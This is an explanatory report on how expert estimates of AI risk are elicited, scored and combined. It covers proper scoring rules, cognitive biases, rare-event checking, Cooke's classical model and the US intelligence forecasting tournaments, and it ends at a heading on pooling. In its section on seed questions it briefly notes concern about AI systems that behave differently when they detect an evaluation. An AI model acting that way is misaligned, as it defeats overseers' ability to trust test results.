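# Expert estimates of AI risk: how they are elicited, checked and combined, and how a shared database could hold them

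## What a risk estimate is and how it can be checked

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting a numerical judgment, with its uncertainty, from a person who knows a subject. Analysts use it when a decision needs numbers and there is too little data to calculate them, for instance on how fast an ice sheet will melt or whether a government will fall within the year. In recent years, researchers have asked panels of specialists and experienced forecasters for such estimates about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the harms they ask about, from large-scale cybercrime to human extinction, have few or no past cases.

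### Probability, ignorance and loss

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI, defining an AI risk as the combination of the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse and the severity of the outcomes.

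An estimate of how likely an event is must express a degree of belief if the event has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick call this degree of belief "probability" and keep the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials. They define the probability scale by imagining a blindfolded draw from a basket of a thousand well-mixed, numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that the number drawn will be 632 or less. The same person can then use that figure to express their confidence about a horse race or any other one-off event. Kaplan and Garrick also respond to the objection that there is too little data to use probability, arguing that probability is the only option when data is scarce.

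A degree of belief combines uncertainty from randomness, which analysts call aleatory, with uncertainty from ignorance, which they call epistemic. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a known chance of 1/6 and only the throw is uncertain, but if the die may be loaded, the chances are unknown too. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die of which the player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The visible sides suggest a 1/3 probability of a star, but that single figure doesn't show that anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have one.

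Lohn argues that ignorance far outweighs randomness in AI risk, and therefore wants experts to state the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability. Touzet and colleagues agree, and attribute the ignorance to short historical records, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and systems whose inner workings are produced by optimisation rather than designed. The distinction matters in practice because more evidence can reduce ignorance but not randomness, such as that in the roll of a fair die.

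Any one kind of harm can cause losses of different sizes, so a full estimate of its risk is a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each level of loss. The figures below are invented and describe what AI-assisted fraud might cost a country's banks in one year.

| Loss in the year | Probability | Chance of a loss at least this large | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | $0 |
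| $10 million | 9% | 10% | $0.9 million |
| $1 billion | 0.9% | 1% | $9 million |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | $100 million |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability, here about $110 million. It is the average over many such years, and no single year would have a loss of about that size. More than 90% of it comes from the last row. If the analyst had put that row's probability at 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss would be about $1 billion, so the total depends mostly on the probability with the least evidence behind it.

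Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same whenever the products are equal. Paté-Cornell considers this expected value useful to someone who cares about average losses, but insufficient for someone who gives extra weight to extreme ones. Most people presumably do give extra weight to extreme losses when they consider catastrophic risks.

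### What a complete estimate contains

The invented table gives a 10% chance that the banks lose anything at all, which could be described as "a 10% risk from AI". Someone who heard only that phrase could just as easily think it meant a 10% chance of human extinction. The phrase has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the event, the threshold, the time span, the scenario and the respondent.

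The event is the kind of harm, and the threshold is the minimum amount of that harm that counts. In the table, raising the threshold from any loss to $1 billion lowers the probability from 10% to 1%. Lohn notes that "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, sets no threshold for how much destruction counts.

The time span can change the figure even more. A 10% chance every year for 75 years compounds to 99.96%, while a 10% chance over the whole 75 years is about 0.14% a year.

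The scenario is what the respondent assumes when giving the estimate. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI matches human experts by 2035, and a 30% chance that AI does so. Together these imply a 3% chance that both happen, and a newspaper could truthfully report the researcher's estimate as either 10% or 3%.

It matters who gives an estimate, because informed people differ widely. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%.

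With the blanks filled in, the claim might read: "In March 2026, 50 bank security specialists gave a median estimate of a 10% chance that AI-assisted fraud would cost the country's banks at least $1 billion in a single calendar year before 2031, assuming no change in the law." In 2031, somebody could look up whether this had happened.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A long record of estimates is stronger evidence of a judge's skill than a single outcome, since events given a 10% chance should sometimes happen. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* lists accuracy, calibration and informativeness as three properties of a good judge. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a judge is well calibrated, events given 10% happen about one time in ten. Informativeness is how strongly the estimates favor one outcome over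 another.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 80% on a third of mornings and 5% on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the first group of days and 5% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into one number. A rule that scores forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if they say 70%, but 0.70 if they say 100%. Statisticians therefore want a rule to be proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines a rule as proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other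 forecast has a worse expected score. Two strictly proper rules are the most widely used.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability given to the event, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% for rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Some researchers also add the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles the score. *Compromising improves forecasting* does this for the same rain forecast and gets 0.18 if it rains, on a scale from 0 to 2. Without the doubling, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, and the one who sorts the days averages 0.085.

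The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero. The 70% forecast scores ln(0.7) = −0.36 if it rains and ln(0.3) = −1.20 if it does not. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. Because the rule penalizes these misses so heavily, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

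The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters in practice for rare harms. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson compares two forecasts, zero and 1 in 400, for an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. On average the Brier score ranks the zero forecast higher because it is closer in absolute terms, even though it rules out something that sometimes happens. Jewson concludes that forecasters should stop using the Brier score. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) instead recommend matching the rule to the task, and using the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths. They also report a common concern about likelihood-based comparisons, that a few surprising events can outweigh a long record.

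### How judgment goes wrong

Experts often give a range instead of a single figure, but the ranges people give are too narrow. In the experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants set lower and upper limits that were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but did so about 30 to 35% of the time. People also seem to barely consider the confidence level requested. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes software developers who gave equally wide ranges for the duration of a task whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. According to the summary of evidence in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people judge the reliability of a given range quite well but have trouble producing their own. An interviewer might therefore do better to offer a range and ask how likely it is to contain the true value.

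Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

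Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* shows that a number people have just considered can sway their estimates, even on a question comparable to AI risk. Between 1985 and 1987, Plous surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some first had to say whether it was above or below 1%, others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. The low figure pulled their own estimates down and the high figures pushed them up, regardless of how much they knew or worried about nuclear war. Professionals are susceptible too. In another study described in the chapter, estate agents toured a house appraised at $135,000. Those who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued it at about $114,000 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at about $129,000. Only one agent in ten named the listing price as a main consideration.

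Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women and asked which sex had more names. Listeners picked whichever sex had the more famous names. Vivid stories about AI, or their absence, could plausibly affect a panel's estimates in the same way.

People mostly treat very small probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked about them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about its tournament on existential risks. *Is expert opinion reliable when estimating transition probabilities?*, a study of liver disease in Egypt, found similar overestimation among physicians. They overestimated the chance of a patient's disease progressing most markedly when the true figure was around 1% or lower. Asking a panel about extinction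 may therefore raise its estimate by an unknown amount.

### The rare-event problem

A weather forecaster with these faults would discover them within weeks, but an expert on rare catastrophes may never do so, because too few of these events occur to check the estimates against.

Suppose two experts estimate the probability of each of 100 independent possible disasters. One says 0.1% every time and the other says 1%, ten times as much. None of the disasters happens. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that adding up a forecaster's log scores for independent events gives the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the whole record. The first expert assigned this record a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905 and the second assigned it 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so the record is about 2.5 times as likely under the first expert's estimates. An observer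 who initially thought each expert equally likely to be right would now put about 71% on the first, which is weak support after 100 resolved questions.

The Brier score hardly separates the two experts, whose averages are 0.000001 and 0.0001 on a scale that runs to 1. When no disasters occur, both rules rank forecasters only by how low their estimates were, so a third person who said zero every time would have a perfect score. If just one of the 100 disasters had occurred, the evidence would instead have favoured the expert who said 1%, by about four to one.

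More questions help, but it would take about 330 independent ones, all in which the event did not happen, to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. Questions about AI are seldom independent, since many of them depend on the same few facts about how capable the systems become and how well safeguards hold.

Seismologists have this problem too, even though they can divide a map into thousands of cells and check each one. Serafini and colleagues considered a comparison over 10,000 cells between a forecast that gives each cell the correct probability of 0.1% and one that gives each cell a third of that. Allowing for chance, the comparison is inconclusive about 79% of the time under the Brier score and 70% under the log score.

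Forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 can be checked against only one outcome. If no catastrophe happens by then, the result will favour the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% over the concerned group's 25% by a factor of 0.999/0.75, or about 1.3. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group's estimate by a factor of 250, but there might be nobody left to check it.

Most estimates of catastrophic risk therefore cannot be checked directly, so researchers use indirect methods. Some ask experts seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, and trust the experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Others train people to forecast events a few months away and score their forecasts, put the same questions to a panel repeatedly, or break a harm into steps for which some data exist.

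## Weighting experts by test questions: nuclear safety and ice sheets

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chances of disasters with few or no past cases long before AI researchers did. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which put probabilities on catastrophic reactor accidents by breaking them into smaller events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails.

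The analysts had too little data for many of these events and relied heavily on expert judgment. The Commission's later study of five US plants, NUREG-1150, had the same problem. *Expert opinion in risk analysis* explains that some of the phenomena were too rare or too severe to study by experiment, so the people who had worked on them were the best available source of information. NUREG-1150 therefore used a formal procedure for choosing experts, training them in probability and recording their reasons. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* says this procedure was a response to criticism and made possible the full uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study lacked. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years.

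Even when opinions are gathered carefully, experts can disagree, and analysts must then decide whom to believe. In the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts and giving more weight to those who do well. He named the method the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical statistics. Nuclear safety was again an early use. From 1990 to 1999, European and US authorities jointly studied uncertainty about reactor accidents, and Cooke and Goossens (1999) drew on that experience in *Structured Expert Judgment*, a guide for other analysts.

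### How the classical model works

For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the highest. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

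The expert does this for the study's own questions and for a set of seed questions from the same field. The experts must not know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst must know them or be able to find them out soon. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. US inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016 and found that 200 were positive, and 48 experts had to estimate that number.

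The analyst then counts how many true values fell in each of an expert's four bands. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1. The test statistic measures how far the actual counts are from that:

Test statistic = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the share that should have (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The calibration score is the p-value of this statistic, which analysts read off a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get counts at least this far from the ideal. Cooke prefers to call it "statistical accuracy" because engineers tend to think that calibrating an expert means adjusting the expert's answers.

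| True values in the four bands (20 seed questions) | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

In the last row every share is 0.25, so the statistic is 40 × [0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45)], or about 20.4. This expert's 90% ranges missed the true value ten times out of 20, when they should have missed about twice. The second row shows that ranges can also be too wide, although the penalty is much milder. (Pearson's version of the chi-square test, which most textbooks teach, would give 35.6 for the last row instead of 20.4.)

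Calibration alone would reward an expert who gives very wide ranges with the right number of misses. The second score, for information, measures how narrow the ranges are. The analyst takes an interval wide enough to contain every expert's answers, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end, and compares the expert's probabilities with a flat distribution over it:

Information score = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ)

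Here wᵢ is the fraction of the interval that band i covers. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score here. The information score does not depend on the true value, so anyone can get a high one by giving very narrow ranges.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores if the calibration score is above a cut-off, and zero otherwise. Suppose the expert in the first row of the table had an information score of 0.55 and the overconfident expert in the last row had 1.15. Even without a cut-off, the overconfident expert would get only about 0.03% of the total weight. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the paper by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, explains that the cut-off makes the weight a proper score in the long run, which means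 that experts get the most weight by answering honestly.

The theory requires a cut-off but does not specify its value, so analysts usually find one by trial. They start with everyone included, then drop the expert with the lowest calibration score, then the next lowest, and so on. Each time, they score the combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the combination that scores best.

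The analyst combines the experts' estimates by averaging their probability distributions, not their percentiles. Cooke and colleagues show why with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range but very unlikely according to both. Averaging the distributions keeps probability in both experts' ranges. Averaging percentiles is a common mistake. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the averaged percentiles failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

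Most experts fail that test too. In 49 studies between 2006 and 2019, only 140 of 530 experts passed. The best and worst calibration scores in a study usually differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Most panels had at least one or two members who passed, and the method depends on finding them.

### Sea-level rise from the ice sheets

Nobody can yet check how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100, and computer models still predict their behavior poorly. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, draws on estimates from 22 specialists, 13 at a workshop in Washington and nine at one near London, in early 2018. The specialists gave percentiles for snowfall, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea, separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The estimates covered four dates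 from 2050 to 2300 and two scenarios, in which warming levels off at 2 °C or at 5 °C above preindustrial temperatures. The researchers left out two participants who had misread the definitions or the baseline.

The other 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. A similar question, from an earlier panel, asked how much mass per square metre Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost, on average, in 2009/10. The 20 experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.52, while their information scores differed by less than a factor of three, so their weights depended almost entirely on calibration. Four of the 20 show this pattern.

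| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| No. 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| No. 6 | 0.026 | 1.68 | 3% |
| No. 1 | 0.000007 | 2.44 | 0% |

Expert 1 gave the most informative answers on the seed questions but had no influence on the result. Eight experts cleared the cut-off of 0.01. The usual search for the best-scoring combination would have set the cut-off at 0.399 and used only experts 3 and 14. Bamber and colleagues chose the lower cut-off to represent more people, which reduced the combined score only from 0.49 to 0.48.

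The weighted panel's median estimate was that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 26 cm by 2100 with 2 °C of warming, with a 95th percentile of 81 cm. With 5 °C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. Adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of other glaciers brings the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above two metres, and the researchers advise planners to consider rises of that size.

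In practice, performance weighting was mostly a way of selecting a few experts. Among the eight who passed, the weights made little difference. For 5 °C of warming in 2100, equal weights give a median of 46 cm and a 95th percentile of 179 cm, while performance weights give 43 cm and 170 cm. These figures leave out about 8 cm from the continuation of present trends. Excluding experts made much more difference. In a separate calculation that treats the ice processes as independent of each other, all 20 experts with equal weights have a median of 81 cm and a 95th percentile of 177 cm, while the two best-scoring experts alone have 51 cm and 130 cm. In the earlier panel of nine, using only the top two nearly halved the mean estimate, from 615 mm to 335 mm.

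The study also covered dependence, which many risk models ignore. Experts estimated how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed their 95th percentile for runoff if its discharge exceeded their 95th percentile for discharge. Experts who expect the extremes to occur together should also expect a higher worst case. For 5 °C in 2300, including these estimates raised the combined 95th percentile from 823 cm to 966 cm. According to Jackson and colleagues, most AI risk models also assume that their parameters are independent, even though a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

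### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Nobody will know for decades which members of the ice-sheet panel were right, so the evidence for performance weighting comes from the seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on these questions in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke collected, but this is not a fair test because analysts used the same questions to set the weights.

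For a fairer test, they used cross-validation, computing the weights from 80% of a study's seed questions and scoring the combined distribution on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible split (45 for a study with ten seed questions). Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 49 studies with 580 seed questions, and performance weights scored higher in 42 of them.

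The gain is less impressive than the number of wins. In the 33 studies, performance weights scored on average 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the seed questions used to set them, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out ones. All of that gain came from narrower ranges. Across the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss in return for much more informative answers. Someone planning for catastrophes might disagree, since a narrower range is more likely to leave out the disaster. The calibration figures are also weak evidence either way, because it is hard to distinguish a good judge from a bad one with two or three held-out questions.

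Other researchers found smaller gains or none. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen tested 14 of the older studies in 2008 by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the rest. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, which is not a statistically significant result. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, then no significant difference across a larger set of 40.

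Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a probability of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of tails drops to 32%, even though the toss to be predicted is a tail. The objection is sound, but it applies less to larger held-out sets. Colson and Cooke also found that several researchers' code disagreed with the standard software. But Cooke invented the method and is an author of both favourable reviews, so an independent replication with checked code would be useful.

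For a single best guess, asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions improves accuracy more than weighting the experts by performance. The usual shortcut is to average the experts' medians. Cooke and colleagues found that this typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as the median of an equally weighted combination did, and 1.65 times as large as the median of a performance-weighted one. In the salmonella study, the average of the medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200. Compared with equal weights, performance weights reduce the error by roughly 12%, and even that may overstate their benefit, since the errors were measured on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

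A more basic objection is that differences between experts may be noise. Someone who scores badly on ten questions may have been unlucky with the choice of questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of the panel's answers. If the differences were noise, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such cases. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of questions. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no real differences between experts.

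The weights can still be unstable. When Cooke and colleagues repeatedly held out three of the 16 seed questions in the 2018 ice-sheet study, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight in some runs and all of it in others. This instability is a good argument for a fixed, low cut-off like the one Bamber and colleagues used. Their weighted result changed little when they removed any one expert or any one seed question.

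### Seed questions for AI risk

Good seed questions resemble the real ones. Bamber and colleagues prefer measurements due in the near future, followed by unfamiliar combinations of existing data. For AI risk, seed questions could come from AI systems' results on published tests. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and had a panel estimate it from the other agents' results. Their panellists were language models, which also reran the ice-sheet study, but human security experts could answer the same hacking questions. An analyst could also use incident records, asking how many AI-assisted fraud cases a named tracker will list next quarter, or what the median reported loss will be.

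Both sources have faults that would affect the seed questions. Jackson and colleagues report that specialists at a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling worried about tests on which the best systems already score near the maximum, developers who tune their systems to the tests, and systems that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. A test result shows that a capability exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how often criminals will use it. Incident records depend on who chooses to report, differ widely in their damage figures, and often don't show whether AI played any part. An expert could do well on questions drawn from these records by knowing how a particular database records incidents.

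A more serious problem is that skill on seed questions may not carry over to the questions that matter. Even for ice sheets, it is partly an assumption that it does, because the seed questions concern recent measurements and the targets lie as far off as 2300. The shuffling test can't settle this, because an expert who was tired all day would do badly on every seed question but might do better on another day. Still, the glaciologists' seed and target questions are about the same kinds of quantity, governed by the same physics. An expert's accuracy on next quarter's fraud figures is a much poorer guide to their accuracy about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers have compared short-run accuracy with long-run views on AI, using forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

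The classical model scores the ranges experts give for quantities, such as centimetres, dollars or success rates, but human extinction is a single event that happens or doesn't. Seed questions about other very rare events would run into the rare-event problem described earlier. Seed questions therefore suit studies that break a harm into measurable steps, such as how many attacks criminals attempt, what share succeed and how much each one costs, because an analyst can find seed questions of nearly the same kind for those steps.

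Cost need not rule this method out. Cooke and colleagues say that most of the work in any elicitation goes into writing clear questions, which analysts ought to do anyway. They advise against mailing questionnaires to large groups and favour interviews or supervised meetings. Carefully designed online methods may do nearly as well. In *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, Cruickshank (2018) compared an interactive online survey with face-to-face interviews, using student volunteers and questions with checkable answers. Where the two were directly comparable, the study found no significant difference in accuracy.

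## Training and pooling a crowd: the US intelligence forecasting tournaments

Cooke's method identifies the few specialists on a panel who already judge their own uncertainty well. In the 2010s, researchers funded by the US intelligence agencies instead recruited thousands of volunteers, taught some of them to forecast, and combined the answers. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) traces this work to the agencies' confident and mistaken claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Partly in response, the agencies created a research division, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), to look for better methods of analysis.

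IARPA ran four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, each lasting eight to ten months. At the start, five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The Good Judgment Project won by so much that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years (Collins, *Better forecasting*). By the end, the project's members had studied over a million forecasts on more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

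### Teams and superforecasters

The project was also an experiment. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on its first two years. The experiment began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The organisers randomly assigned them to receive no training, training in probability, or training in imagining different scenarios. They also randomly assigned how people worked. Some forecast alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Others traded in a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast.

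Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. Forecasters received a flat payment for taking part ($150 in the first year), and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board.

After the first year, the organisers named the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year on the scale from 0 to 2. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

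| Group in the second year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Working in a team helped more than training did, and training made no consistent difference to people in teams. The superforecasters beat everyone else by a wide margin. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their first-year results had been mostly luck.

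It is harder to say why the superforecasters did so well. The organisers put all 60 in elite teams, leaving no equally good forecasters outside those teams for comparison. The superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Frequent updating helps a lot on a question that the news will settle within months, and presumably much less on one about the year 2100. But updating can't explain the whole gap, because the superforecasters were already far ahead in a question's first week.

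### What the training taught and how much it helped

The probability module took about 45 minutes. Its main lesson was to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. For example, a trained forecaster asked whether a government will fall this year first looks up how often comparable governments have fallen, then considers what is special about this one. The module also taught people to average several estimates when they could find them, to extend trends with care, and to watch for overconfidence. It included quiz questions to check their understanding.

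Calibration training elsewhere relies more on practice with ranges. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant and author of the business book *How to Measure Anything*, teaches it to managers in workshops of about half a day. Participants give 90% ranges for general-knowledge questions, count how many of the ranges contain the true answer, and try again with new questions. Hubbard also has them compare betting on each range with spinning a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel has made the range too narrow.

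This kind of practice gives people feedback on their own record. Chang and colleagues' review of earlier research suggests that feedback matters, because just telling people about their biases does little to reduce them.

The tournaments provide the better evidence because the organisers assigned training at random. Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people working alone in all four years. Training improved the average Brier score by about 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The trained group was ahead at both the beginning and the end of each year, so the effect of an hour or less of training lasted at least eight months. It may last longer, but this is hard to measure because the organisers revised the training module every year and let people reread it.

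A later randomized trial, reported in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), supports the finding. One group took a 30-minute training and the other read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group's forecasts were more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect.

However, a reanalysis of the original tournaments found that training did not reliably improve forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, looked only at people who were new in the second, third or fourth season, 214 of them trained and 199 untrained. Over the three seasons, the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. The training had changed how people reasoned, since the trained group's written explanations contained more statistics and more facts.

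The two analyses of the tournaments cover different people. Chang and colleagues counted only those who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and in the first year the training led people to attempt fewer. Karvetski and colleagues used data from people who had explained their forecasts in writing, and who may have been careful enough to need the training less. A short training probably produces a small gain on questions like those in the tournaments. It takes so little time that a panel organiser has no good reason to leave it out.

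Hubbard reports that most participants are well calibrated by the end of a workshop, but the main evidence is their scores on more quiz questions the same day. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, by a staff member of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, also describes quick improvement from short calibration training, much of it through a computer game. Neither account shows that people who become calibrated on trivia stay calibrated when they estimate the risks of their own business.

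### Does training help with rare events?

Training can make forecasts less accurate when something unlikely happens, as it did on a first-year question about whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011. Such events had occurred in roughly 20% of four-month periods. The project's best forecasters started near that figure and lowered their forecasts as the weeks went by. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would earn those scores.

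The trained teams had followed sensible advice and were unlucky. A single question can't show that the advice was bad, and an event with a 20% chance is not very rare. More worryingly, when forecasters gave an outcome a probability of 100% soon after a question opened, it happened only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues blame a failure to update, which is also a risk for an expert who rules out a catastrophe in 2100, because that expert will have few occasions to update.

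Other results suggest that good forecasters' small probabilities contain information. In a test described in Mellers and colleagues' 2019 review, rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points made them significantly less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman, who worked on a larger study of the same kind, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. But researchers could score these events within a few months, and the results provide little evidence about whether anyone can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

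The training may also help less with unprecedented harms. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the taught principles they had used. Chang and colleagues found that using comparison classes, the groups of similar past cases that supply base rates, was associated with better accuracy, but using the module's political principles was not. An analyst can find a comparison class for bank fraud, but there is no obvious one for the loss of control over an AI system. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on plans for further research, proposes testing how reliably each forecaster handles small probabilities and weighting their answers accordingly. This would extend performance weighting to small probabilities, where it is most needed.

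### Four ways to pool probabilities

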